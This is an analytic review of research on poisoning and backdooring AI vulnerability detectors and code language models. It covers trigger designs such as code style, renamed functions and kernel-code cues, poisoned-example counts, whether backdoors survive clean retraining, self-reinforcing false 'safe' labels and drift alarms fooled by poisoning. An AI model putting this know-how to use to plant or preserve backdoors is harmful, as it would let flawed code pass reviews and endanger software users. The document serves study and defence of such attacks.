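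Kernel code activated this backdoor, rather than a fixed string. The models recognised the code from file paths and style, including in four files that were absent from the training data. To make them this selective, Mada included 787 clean examples of similar C code from other projects. An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset couldn't count on it containing similar clean examples. The prompts also gave the flaw's location, so the test doesn't show that a backdoor could make the models overlook one. Mada works for AISLE, which sells security software, and the article promotes the company's product.

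*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used the formatting of a developer's Python code as the trigger. The attacks targeted models with between 14 and 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. When the trigger style was present, the best attack made a model write code with an input-validation flaw 95% of the time. Each type of flaw took between 13,638 and 32,706 training examples, mixing poisoned and clean ones, so this isn't evidence that a handful would be enough.

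| Experiment | Task | Largest model | Poisoned examples | Measured vulnerability detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Vulnerability detection | 3 billion parameters | About 2,185 | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Writing text | 13 billion | 250 | No |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, tests of quantity | Using tools | 4 billion | 750 or more | No |
| Paxton-Fear, in Digital Trends | Writing code | Not stated | 10 | No |
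| Mada | Repairing vulnerabilities | 117 billion | 802 | No |
| Tran and colleagues | Completing code | 70 billion | Thousands | No |

Some 2026 research covers vulnerability detection or recent reasoning models without poisoning training data. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) tests, on 47 code samples, whether a backdoor hidden in a language model's instructions can make it label vulnerable code as safe. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) attack reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by altering the user's prompt.

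Nobody appears to have published a test of how many poisoned training examples would make a frontier model pass vulnerable code in a review. This may be harder than making a model produce gibberish, because the model would have to ignore a flaw it has otherwise learned to recognise, and an agent can also run tests or read other files that reveal the problem. Later training might also remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors they planted during initial training did not survive further training, although they tested this only on relatively small models.

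None of this rules the attack out. The clone-detection experiments showed that a trigger can override a task a model does well, and Pallakonda's agents did the user's legitimate work while secretly uploading credentials. A convincing test would start with a model that finds real flaws reliably, and would plant a known number of examples in its training data. After completing its normal training, the model would review the same vulnerable programs with and without the trigger. Only the companies that train frontier models could run the whole experiment, because outsiders can't add examples to the original training data in a controlled way.

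## Why does detection get worse over time without an attacker?

Software keeps changing after a detector is trained, and people find flaws in old code, some of which the training data had labeled "safe". Detectors score much lower on later vulnerabilities than on ordinary benchmarks, but much of that gap comes from unfamiliar projects and kinds of flaw, and would have existed on the detector's first day of use.

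### What can change

Let x be a function's code and y its true label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution of features and labels. For a detector, this is P(x, y), or how often each combination of code and label occurs. It can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

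If only the code changes, the distribution of code, P(x), shifts, while the probability that a given piece of code is vulnerable, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a project replaces `strcpy(dst, src)` with its own helper, `buf_copy(dst, src)`, which doesn't check the length either. A function that passes unchecked input to the helper is as vulnerable as before, but a detector that learned to associate `strcpy` with flaws may miss it.

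The share of vulnerable code, P(y), can change while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose developers add the missing length check to half of the functions that call `memcpy` without one. The vulnerable functions that remain look the same as before, so the detector's recall and false-positive rate don't change. Its precision falls because it finds fewer real flaws but raises about the same number of false alarms. For the invented detector in the first section, halving the share of vulnerable functions from 2% to 1% would lower precision from 24.6% to 13.9%.

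Finally, the relation between code and label, P(y | x), can change. A function like the one in the first section divides by a number its callers supply, in the line `return total / count;`. If somebody adds a caller that can pass zero, the function becomes vulnerable although its text is the same. A detector that takes only this text as input must then be wrong either before the change or after it.

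### Flaws that people find later

Discovering a flaw late changes the function's recorded label without changing the code or its true label. If people have found a share d of the flaws in a group of similar functions, the recorded labels have the same effect as flipping the labels of a share r = 1 − d of the vulnerable functions, so the detector flags fewer functions. d is probably lowest for the newest code, because people have had the least time to examine it. A team that retrains on recent code therefore gets the least reliable "safe" labels, even though that code provides the most relevant examples.

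In *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025) used the publication dates of CVE records to work out which flaws people knew about in each year. They conclude that up to a third of the labels can be wrong in this way. That figure is the average for the encryption library OpenSSL, and it is probably high largely because of 2013, when the dataset had only 36 known records. The average for the Linux kernel was about 1%.

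Late discovery of vulnerabilities also distorts tests. In an extra experiment, Paramitha and colleagues added to the test set functions that people had believed safe at the time but later found vulnerable. They labelled these functions "safe". The models flagged most of them, and precision dropped because these correct warnings counted as false positives.

### Why random splits hide the problem

Researchers usually shuffle a dataset and set aside part of it for testing. The model may then train on a fix from 2019 and be tested on a similar flaw from 2017, perhaps in the same project. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* calls this temporal bias. With a shuffled test, the training labels also include flaws that nobody knew about at the time of the test examples. Researchers can avoid the first problem by training only on examples from before a cutoff date and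 testing on later ones. To avoid the second, they also have to restrict the training labels to what people knew at the cutoff.

Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues (2023) tested the two corrections one after the other in *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*. They trained a random forest on twelve measurements of each file, such as its length, to predict which files in two PHP web applications, phpMyAdmin and Moodle, contained flaws. With shuffled data, precision on phpMyAdmin was 98% and recall was 78%.

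They then trained on three consecutive releases and tested on the next, still using labels with full hindsight. The results were as good or better. One likely reason is that neighbouring releases share most of their files, so a file with an old flaw appears in both training and test data. But when they discarded safe files until there were as many safe files as vulnerable ones, precision fell to between 20% and 40%, compared with over 90% for shuffled data.

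Scores became lower and much more erratic when they used only the labels known at each release date. Part of this drop may come from the test, because they applied the same incomplete labels to the test files. Jimenez and colleagues (2019) had restricted only the training labels and tested with full hindsight. Sellitto and colleagues report that the average correlation between predictions and labels in that study was 0.08 for Linux, 0.22 for OpenSSL and 0.10 for the network analyser Wireshark, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Late discovery of vulnerabilities can therefore seriously harm training as well as the test.

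### Labels rebuilt for each year

In their main experiment, Paramitha and colleagues asked whether detectors improve as more vulnerabilities become known. They used Big-Vul's data on Linux, OpenSSL and the PDF library Poppler, along with a fourth dataset based on the National Vulnerability Database. They trained five models, including CodeBERT and LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT.

The main experiment trained a separate model for each year, using 80% of the records whose CVE had appeared by then. Each model was tested on a held-out 10% of the same records, and then on the records from the following year. Functions whose flaws were still unknown were removed instead of being labelled "safe", so the experiment measures the effect of date order without the wrong labels that a real team would have had.

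Three of the five models (CodeBERT, LineVul and ReGVD) had significantly lower recall on the following year's records. For these models, a random recall score from the same-period tests had a 70% to 75% chance of being higher than a random score from the next-year tests. Precision did not differ significantly for any model.

Paramitha and colleagues used the Mann-Kendall test to look for improvement over the years. The test compares every pair of years, adding one if the later year has the higher score and subtracting one if it has the lower. A total far from zero indicates a trend. They ran 40 tests, one for precision and one for recall on each combination of model and dataset. Only one showed a significant rise, in the recall of the model VulDeePecker on its own dataset. They conclude that most models "are not learning".

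There were too few years of data to support such a strong conclusion. Poppler had at most five years of test data, so even a rise in every year would not have met the threshold for significance. On OpenSSL, which had six, a model would have had to improve every year to meet it. Of the 40 totals, 28 were above zero and three were below, although results from the same dataset are not independent. More data may have helped slightly. The tests found no significant decline either.

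### Updating a detector every two months

A team can respond to drift by training the detector on new examples, but this can make it worse on old ones. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that encode what the model learned from old data. If the old examples are no longer in the training set, training does not correct the model when it gets worse at them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

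In *Enhancing Continual Learning for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Dou, Bahsi and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) compared eight ways of updating a detector. They fine-tuned phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones. They sorted the functions by CVE disclosure date into 42 two-month windows from 2018 to 2024, with a median of 743 functions per window. Because the same fix often appears in several branches of a project, they kept only the earliest copy of each function.

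After each update, they tested the model on the next window and on earlier ones. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for vulnerable and repaired functions. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Training data for each update | Next window | One window back | Six windows back |
|---|---|---|---|
| New window, plus uncertain old examples balanced by class | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.710 |
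| All windows so far | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| New window, plus examples from the previous one | 0.659 | 0.791 | 0.729 |
| New window, plus uncertain old examples | 0.659 | 0.734 | 0.706 |
| New window, with more weight on the rarer class | 0.651 | 0.718 | 0.687 |
| New window only | 0.651 | 0.713 | 0.693 |
| New window, plus examples from the previous three | 0.622 | 0.702 | 0.673 |
| New window, with limits on how the parameters change | 0.599 | 0.612 | 0.584 |
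| None (phi-2 without fine-tuning) | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.493 |

Dou and colleagues' strategy performed best, but it beat training on the new window alone by only 0.016. Training on all the data so far did slightly worse than their strategy and took 138 minutes per update, compared with about seven.

The backward scores are weak evidence about forgetting. The model trained on the new window alone started from the original phi-2 each time, so it had no earlier fine-tuning to forget. Its score still fell by 0.020 between one window back and six windows back. The best strategy's score fell by 0.031, so forgetting may account for only about 0.01 of that. The larger drop from 0.791 to 0.729 is partly an artefact, because the 0.791 comes from a window that supplied some of the training examples. The backward scores in the second row may be copies of the forward score. They are all 0.661, but a model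 trained on the old windows should do better on those windows than on new ones.

One comparison in the table supports the case against random splits. The model trained on a single window scored 0.713 on the window before it but 0.651 on the one after. Across the whole experiment, the two tests cover nearly the same windows, so harder test data can't explain the gap. Predicting earlier flaws from later ones seems easier than the reverse, and a random split lets the model do both.

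Dou and colleagues didn't measure how fast an outdated detector declines, because they never tested an unchanged detector on successive windows. Their comparison of window lengths suggests that the decline is slow. Models trained on one year of data and tested on the next averaged 0.669, slightly more than models using two-month windows, though they also had more training data. The lowest scores came in isolated dips. Models trained on the new window alone scored 0.539 for May and June 2019 and 0.548 for the same months of 2020. Dou and colleagues link the first dip to new kinds of processor flaw and the second to the pandemic, but test neither explanation.

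Phi-2 came out in December 2023, and its original training text probably included much of the code in these tests. The scores may therefore overstate how well it would do on code it has not seen.

### Later flaws in Linux and Chromium

Lu and Lagaisse did test detectors without updating them. Their test set, VentiVul, contains the 200 Linux and Chromium flaws mentioned in the first section, all disclosed from May 2025 onwards. LineVul's F1 fell sharply on it. But vulnerable functions are rare in VentiVul, which lowers F1 even if the detector works as well as before. The third column below shows what F1 would have been, by calculation, if recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same and only the share of vulnerable code had changed.

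| LineVul's training data | F1 on its own test set | Expected F1 at 2% vulnerable | Actual F1 on VentiVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 91% | 88% | 6.9% |
| Devign | 60% | 8% | 3.9% |

For the model trained on Devign, the rarity of vulnerable code accounts for most of the fall. The model also flagged about 99% of the safe functions, which made it useless. For the model trained on Big-Vul, rarity accounts for only about three points of the fall. Its recall fell from 86% to 35%, and its false-positive rate rose from about 0.2% to 18%.

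The age of the code doesn't explain the Big-Vul result well either. When Lu and Lagaisse tested the same model on Devign, whose code dates from roughly the same years as Big-Vul's, its recall was only 1%. On VentiVul, it found at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium flaws but for none of the Linux flaws, although both groups date from the same period.

Lu and Lagaisse also tested four open-weight language models of up to 32 billion parameters that had not been trained on labelled vulnerabilities. The models' F1 was below 6% in nearly every setting. All four were released before May 2025 and were given one function at a time, so the result doesn't apply to current models working as agents.

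### Is the decline gradual?

*AsmRAG* (2026) tested malware detectors on programs from four successive periods after their training data ended. The F1 of EMBER, a standard detector, fell gradually from 0.948 to 0.936, 0.922 and then 0.905 over about 18 months. None of the three main vulnerability detection studies above has a comparable series for an unchanged detector.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) make the closest attempt to separate the effects of time and unfamiliarity. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on vulnerable C and C++ functions paired with their repaired versions, then tested it on familiar kinds of example and on three unfamiliar groups. A pair counted as correct only if the model classified both versions correctly.

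| Test group | Pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 39.5% |
| New kinds of fix | 22.5% |
| Flaws disclosed in 2024 | 19.8% |
| New projects | 18.9% |

Independent coin tosses would get 25% of pairs right. The lower scores don't necessarily mean the model learned something backwards, because the two versions of a function are often nearly identical, and a model that gives both the same answer always gets the pair wrong.

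Newer flaws were much harder for the model than familiar ones, but about as hard as new projects and new kinds of fix. Accuracy on individual functions was 57.4% for the 2024 flaws and 51.7% for new projects, a difference that could be due to chance because the groups had only 121 and 148 pairs. By these figures, the model missed about 46% of vulnerable functions in both groups but raised more false alarms on new projects. The 2024 group may also contain kinds of fix missing from the training data, so part of its difficulty may be unrelated to age. The experiment covered only one later year, so it can't show whether the loss grows steadily.

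Code from 2024 was farthest from the training data in CodeBERT's internal representation, but accuracy was lowest on new projects. Distance from the training data is therefore an unreliable indicator of how much detection has worsened.

General language models have shown a similar pattern. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Java files containing known flaws. F1 was about 20 points lower on a company's private code than on open-source projects. When they split the open-source flaws by date, F1 was between 5 and 26 points lower for those recorded from 2023 onwards, but there were only 19 such flaws, and the drop was statistically significant for just one model. The flawed code may also be older than its CVE record, so a model could have seen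 it in training. The private code came from a single product, and all five models are now old.

Most of the measured loss thus seems to be a failure to generalise that the detector has from the start. The decline afterwards is smaller and less certain. A team that tests its detector first on shuffled data and later on new code will mistake the whole difference for decline over time.

Better training can reduce the initial failure. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) found that many detectors lost up to 33% of their performance on independent data. But it also found that a model trained on TitanVul, a more carefully built dataset, scored higher on an independent test (0.767) than on TitanVul itself (0.584). In *Data and Context Matter* (2025), CodeBERT's F1 fell only from 91% on Big-Vul to 87% on PrimeVul. That comparison may be too favourable, because Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul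 partly from the commits in Big-Vul.

Training a model to reason about code may help more. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a specialised language model that scored an F1 of 0.719 on kinds of Python flaw missing from its training data and 0.723 on the whole test set. In C, it did slightly better on the unfamiliar kinds. A version without the reasoning training lost 38% of its F1 on unfamiliar Python flaws and 13% on those in C. These tests vary the kind of flaw but not the date of the code, so they don't show how well the model would work on later code.

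## What happens to poisoned data when a detector is retrained?

A detector's weights stay fixed after training, so new poisoned examples have no effect until the developer retrains it. Until then, an attacker can still use an existing backdoor or rewrite code to mislead the detector. Drift gives the developer a reason to retrain, but the new training data can include poisoned examples that the attacker has published since the last update.

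General language models that work as agents are a partial exception, because some of them store notes or look up earlier cases. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that corrupts an agent's memory and needs no training.

*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a risk of regularly updating malware detectors. Security companies keep retraining their detectors on new files from public sources such as VirusTotal, so an attacker can poison the training set by uploading files to those sources. In the experiments, malware that contained the trigger escaped detection completely once poisoned files made up 7.5% of the training set on average. Shapira and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to upload a few million files to be certain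 of success.

### Three ways to update

A developer can retrain a detector on all the data collected so far, retrain it on a recent window of that data, or continue training the existing model on new data only. The first two options can start each time from the same public model, such as CodeBERT, so the new detector inherits nothing from the old one. Continued training keeps the old model's weights and whatever it has learned.

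In the invented example below, a team first trains a detector on 20,000 functions collected over four quarters. An attacker has poisoned 400 of them, 100 in each quarter. The team then collects 5,000 clean functions every quarter. The table shows how many poisoned functions each update uses and what share of the training data they make up.

| Quarters after first training | All data | Four-quarter window | New data only |
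|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 (2.00%) | 400 (2.00%) | 400 (2.00%) |
| 1 | 400 (1.60%) | 300 (1.50%) | 0 |
| 2 | 400 (1.33%) | 200 (1.00%) | 0 |
| 4 | 400 (1.00%) | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 400 (0.67%) | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the attacker keeps adding 100 examples every quarter to the 5,000 clean ones. The poisoned share stays just under 2% under either policy. The number of poisoned examples stays at 400 with a window, but reaches 1,200 after eight quarters if the team keeps everything.

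A window therefore forces the attacker to keep adding poisoned examples. If a repository host closes the attacker's accounts, the last poisoned examples leave the training data within a year, even if nobody identifies them. However, the window contains only recent code, which has the least reliable "safe" labels. A team that keeps all its data can also correct old labels as people discover more flaws, provided it rebuilds the labels at each update instead of only adding new ones.

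Vulnerable code that passed while the backdoor worked stays in the project even after the poisoned data is removed, unless the team scans it again with the retrained detector.

### Why a falling share may not disarm a backdoor

When the team keeps all its data, the poisoned share falls by two thirds over eight quarters, but all 400 poisoned examples remain in the training set. That may be enough for the attack to keep working, since 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested in the gibberish experiment.

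Clean data contradicts the backdoor only if some of it is vulnerable code that contains the trigger. Suppose that 0.5% of clean functions contain the trigger and that half of those are vulnerable. Among all functions with the trigger, the share labelled "vulnerable" would rise from 10% at the start to 21% after eight quarters. That would weaken the link between the trigger and the "safe" label, but most functions with the trigger would still be labelled "safe".

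A very small attack can still fade as the dataset grows, as the 20-function backdoor in the code summariser did.

Clean data does more to repair label flipping, and detection can recover gradually even if nobody finds the false labels. Suppose the 400 poisoned examples are buffer overflows that the attacker relabelled "safe", out of 600 overflows in the original data, and each quarter adds 150 correctly labelled ones. The relabelled share falls from 67% to 44% after two quarters and 22% after eight. By the threshold calculation for label flipping, the detector flags no overflows at first. After two quarters, it flags functions whose true probability of being vulnerable is above 0.9, and after eight quarters, those above 0.64.

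### Do backdoors survive further clean training?

If the team continues training the old model, the backdoor can remain in the weights even when the new training data contains no poisoned examples. Clean functions without the trigger don't directly train the model to respond differently to it. But training on them changes weights that the backdoor also uses, which may weaken the backdoor.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on vulnerability detection in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*. They poisoned 2% of Devign's training data and trained CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, another small code model, on it. They then trained the backdoored models further on clean examples equal to 10% of the training set. The table shows the share of functions labelled "vulnerable" that the models passed when the trigger was present.

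| Trigger | Model | Before clean training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed function | CodeBERT | 100% | 98.8% |
| Renamed function | CodeT5 | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| Renamed function | UniXcoder | 98.5% | 92.3% |
| Fragment added to names | CodeBERT | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Fragment added to names | CodeT5 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Fragment added to names | UniXcoder | 99.8% | 96.2% |

These figures understate how much of the backdoor is lost. A detector that had completely lost its backdoor might still score around 60%, judging by the clean CodeBERT that Lee and colleagues tested with a similar renaming. Even so, CodeBERT's drop of 1.2 points from 100% is tiny.

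A bigger limitation is that the further training probably changed only the last layer of each model. Sun and colleagues used the same settings as for their own backdoor-removal method, which leaves the other layers unchanged. The last layer turns the model's internal representation of a function into a classification. If earlier layers detect the trigger, this training couldn't change that. An ordinary update usually changes every layer, so it might weaken the backdoor more.

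Another experiment on Devign suggests that a backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning too, if the attacker prepares it well. In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker plants the backdoor in PLBART or CodeT5 during pre-training, before a victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data. The resulting detectors gave the attacker's chosen answer, whether "vulnerable" or "safe", between 98.7% and 100% of the time. On clean code, they were about as accurate as detectors built from clean models.

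Resetting PLBART's final layers before fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate for "safe" only from 100% to 83%, so much of the backdoor was probably deeper in the model. This attacker had full control of pre-training, far more than someone planting labels would have. The result still matters to a team that starts each update from the same public model, because starting over removes old poison only if that model is clean.

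Results for larger language models are more mixed. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted an ordinary backdoor in a model that judges whether text is positive or negative. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after one round of fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task. Representative older attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds, while a backdoor designed to persist kept over 99%. The attacker in that case also trained the whole model before releasing it, so the decline of ordinary backdoors is probably a better guide to what would happen to planted labels.

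Souly and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive further training on clean data, both in initial training and in fine-tuning. They gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output to German, then continued its initial training on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training. In the fine-tuning experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on poisoned examples first and then on clean ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack almost never worked.

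The hypothetical team would need five years to collect that many examples at 5,000 a quarter. The comparison is rough because a vulnerability detector is a different kind of model, and teams usually train on each new batch several times.

Training that directly opposed the attacker's behaviour worked much faster. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger, and 100 examples of German questions answered in English, none containing the trigger, cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. For a detector, the nearest equivalent would be vulnerable functions with correct labels, which any clean update already includes. Such functions had little effect in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, though that may be because only the last layer could change.

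Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to discover. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned model switched language in response to some strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly removed most of these accidental responses, while the response to the real trigger declined slowly. A maintainer who tested the model after a few updates would see fewer strange outputs.

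Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* that three well-known backdoors in image recognition models stopped working after the model had learned two or three new tasks. Each task introduced new kinds of object, which is a larger change than adding three months of new C functions. A detector that keeps doing the same job probably changes less at each update, so a backdoor has a better chance of surviving.

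Methods that prevent forgetting may also preserve backdoors. Cui and colleagues report that backdoors lasted longer when the developer repeated old examples during later training or froze some of the weights. But ordinary backdoors failed in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, even though the image model used a method that preserves its earlier predictions, so a developer can't count on a backdoor either surviving or disappearing. Huang and colleagues saw similar variation in 115 tests in which they installed a second backdoor in language-model agents that already had one. About 56% of the original backdoors disappeared. The others survived, weakened, or began to trigger the second backdoor's action.

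Nobody appears to have followed a poisoned vulnerability detector through several realistic updates. Sun and colleagues tested only one round of further training, while the phi-2 study covered 42 periods but included no deliberate poisoning. Researchers also haven't compared the three update policies on the same poisoned data, so the invented example shows how many planted examples remain, but not how well the attack would still work.

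### How missed flaws become "safe" examples

An update can also add wrong labels that the detector itself caused. Suppose a team reviews the code its detector flags, labels the confirmed flaws "vulnerable", and adds everything that passed to the next training set as "safe". Any flaw the detector missed then becomes an example of safe code, unless somebody finds it another way first.

Take a group of functions that look the same to the detector, a share p of which are vulnerable. Reviewers find every flaw in the code that the detector flags. In code that passes, testing and user reports reveal a share d of the flaws before the next update. The share labelled "vulnerable" in the new data is then

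- p if the detector flagged the group
- dp if the detector passed it

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.3, those shares are 90% and 27%. Whether a detector flags the group or passes it, the resulting data trains its successor to do the same. To escape this loop without outside help, the team would have to find more than 56% of the missed flaws by other means.

A temporary attack could therefore have a lasting effect. Suppose an attacker relabels enough examples to make the detector pass the group, then stops. A four-quarter window discards the last of the planted labels after a year, but by then the window is full of false "safe" labels that the team itself has added. Drift can start the same loop without an attacker if a familiar flaw appears in new code in a form that the detector misses.

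Using a backdoor could also help it survive retraining. If vulnerable code containing the trigger passes the detector and enters the next training set labeled "safe", it becomes a poisoned example, because it pairs the trigger with a false label. The attacker would no longer have to plant training data separately, although getting enough vulnerable functions into the project might still be difficult.

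The loop occurs only if the detector's verdicts influence the labels. If a team trains only on public vulnerability-fixing commits, and other people find most of those flaws, its detector has little effect on the data. The risk is greatest for a company that trains on its own code and relies on the detector to decide what people review.

Nobody seems to have measured this loop in vulnerability detection, but malware researchers have tested a similar one. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself as new apps arrive. DroidEvolver combines five simple models and uses their joint prediction as the label for each app it learns from. They trained it on three months of data from 2015, then ran it on 1,000 random apps a month until the end of 2016. Its F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7, compared with over 0.8 when it received the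 true labels.

They call the problem self-poisoning. It began in the first month of testing, so the figures don't show how much of the damage came from errors building up over successive updates. The wrong labels also included both safe code marked as vulnerable and vulnerable code marked as safe, whereas a team that reviews every alert would mainly make the second mistake.

The study's main purpose was to find out whether a detector needs new features as malware changes. A feature is a property of an app that the model takes as input, such as whether the app uses a particular system function. Chen and colleagues collected about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021 and retrained a detector every month on the previous three months of data. For one version, they always used the 20,000 features chosen in early 2015, and for another they chose new features each month.

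The two versions performed almost equally well for the whole period, although the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. A detector that was never retrained got steadily worse. The detector therefore needed retraining, but its features didn't need to change. DroidEvolver gave the same result when it learned from true labels, but when it learned from its own predictions, adding new features improved its F1.

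Chen and colleagues don't explain why the features mattered only with unreliable labels, and they say the finding needs more research. The result doesn't transfer directly to CodeBERT, which reads the text of a function instead of a chosen list of features. But it does suggest that developers should test update policies with some wrong labels in the training data. The best policies in the phi-2 study performed so similarly that a modest amount of poisoning might easily change their order.

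## How can poisoning be told apart from drift?

If a detector starts missing more vulnerable code, a maintainer can't tell from the lower recall alone whether somebody has poisoned the training data or the code has changed. Running an older version of the detector alongside the current one can separate harm done by an update from difficulty with new code, but it misses most backdoors and can't show whether anyone added wrong labels on purpose.

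| | Drift | Broad label flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Code changes, or people find new kinds of flaw | Somebody plants false labels | Somebody plants examples that pair a trigger with "safe" |
| When it starts | Any time after training | At an update | At an update, though the harm begins when the attacker uses the trigger |
| Code affected | Mostly new code | Old and new code | Code that contains the trigger |
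| Effect of retraining on recent clean data | Usually helps | Gradually repairs the damage | May leave the backdoor in place |
| Recall on a trusted test set | Lower on new code | Lower on old and new code | Often unchanged |

The timing of a drop in recall is most informative when compared with the dates of the detector's updates, because newly planted examples have no effect until the next update. If recall drops between updates, the code may have drifted, the software around the model may have a fault, or someone may have started using a backdoor from an earlier update. If recall drops at an update, the cause may be poisoning, forgetting, or a mistake in preparing the data.

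### Is a sudden change a sign of an attack?

*AI Data Security* (2025) offers a simpler test. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies consider drift more likely if a model changes slowly, and an attempted compromise more likely if it changes abruptly and dramatically, because attackers often want quick, large effects. They cite no data for this rule, and on the same page they list causes of drift that could easily be abrupt, such as a data source switching from miles to kilometres or a company merger.

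Even if attacks typically caused sudden drops, most sudden drops could have other causes, because attacks seem to be rare. Suppose an attacker poisons 10 of every 1,000 updates, and eight of those cause a sudden drop. If 10% of the other 990 updates also cause one, that adds 99 drops, and attacks account for about 7% of the total. These figures are invented, but the real share of poisoned updates may be even lower, since nobody is publicly known to have poisoned a vulnerability detector's labels.

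Attackers can also poison a detector gradually. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, poisoned a system that learned the normal pattern of network traffic and flagged departures from it. Trained on clean data, the system missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. When the attacker added an average of 10% more traffic to the relevant links for one week, the system missed 24% of attacks the following week. In a slower version called "Boiling Frog", the attacker raised the volume by only 5% a week for three weeks and then had a 50% chance of evading detection.

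Accepting only gradual changes doesn't necessarily prevent poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studies detectors that retrain only on data that raised no alert. This makes the attack harder because the poisoned data has to look normal at every step, but the attacker could still train the detector to accept particular false readings, such as a low water level in a tank that is actually full.

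The rule fails in the other direction when a detector meets something it has never seen. In *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), three network intrusion detectors had a macro-F1 of about 0.8 when the training and test data were shuffled together, but about 0.02 when the test data came strictly after the training data. Seven families of attack were missing from the earlier data, and the one model whose results the study breaks down by family detected none of them. When the data was kept in time order but every family appeared in both parts, the scores stayed near 0.8, so the collapse came from unfamiliar attacks, and the passage of time did little harm by itself.

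A vulnerability detector's recall could collapse in a similar way without any attack if its owner imported a large unfamiliar project, because detectors do much worse on projects missing from their training data. Recall across the company's code might fall within a day.

A faulty update can also look like drift or an attack. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. If the software fails to match customers with their listening records, it fills in zeros, and the customers appear to have stopped listening. The model's predictions then get worse, although the customers have not changed.

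They simulated this fault and tested two ways of estimating the model's F1 without new labels. One assumes that the customers have changed, and the other assumes that the recording has changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What really happened | Method assuming changed customers | Method assuming changed recording | Assuming no change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
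| Software failed to match records | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was right, but less accurate than assuming no change when the assumption was wrong. A maintainer who guesses the wrong cause for a drop in performance may therefore also misjudge its size. For a vulnerability detector, the equivalent fault might be a new version of a preprocessing tool that truncates long functions, so the flawed line never reaches the model.

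Finally, a backdoor may cause no visible change at all, sudden or gradual, as the CodePoisoner results showed.

### Drift alarms under attack

Some systems use a drift alarm, a program that monitors a model or its data and signals a change. A common kind counts the model's errors and triggers a replacement when they become more frequent. Poisoned labels can cause false alarms, because a correct prediction counts as an error if its label is wrong. The replacement model then trains on the most recent data, including the poisoned examples, so the alarm may help the attacker.

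The most direct study of this problem comes from data-stream mining, which deals with models that learn continuously from arriving data. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue that existing alarms can't distinguish real drift from drift faked by an attacker. They tested two attacks on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples. Half the streams were artificial, and half came from fields such as physics and network security. One attack randomly mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples. The other inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial examples, with each block forming a consistent false pattern.

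Korycki and Krawczyk compared five standard alarms with one of their own, using the same type of decision tree each time. With 5% or 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell but remained acceptable. At higher rates, the trees that relied on standard alarms came close to random guessing on many streams. The blocks did more damage, and with enough of them those trees did worse than random guessing. The effect is surprisingly large, because even 100 blocks contain only 25,000 examples, or at most 2.5% of a stream. The researchers suggest that the blocks dominated the updates and forced the tree to adapt to false information.

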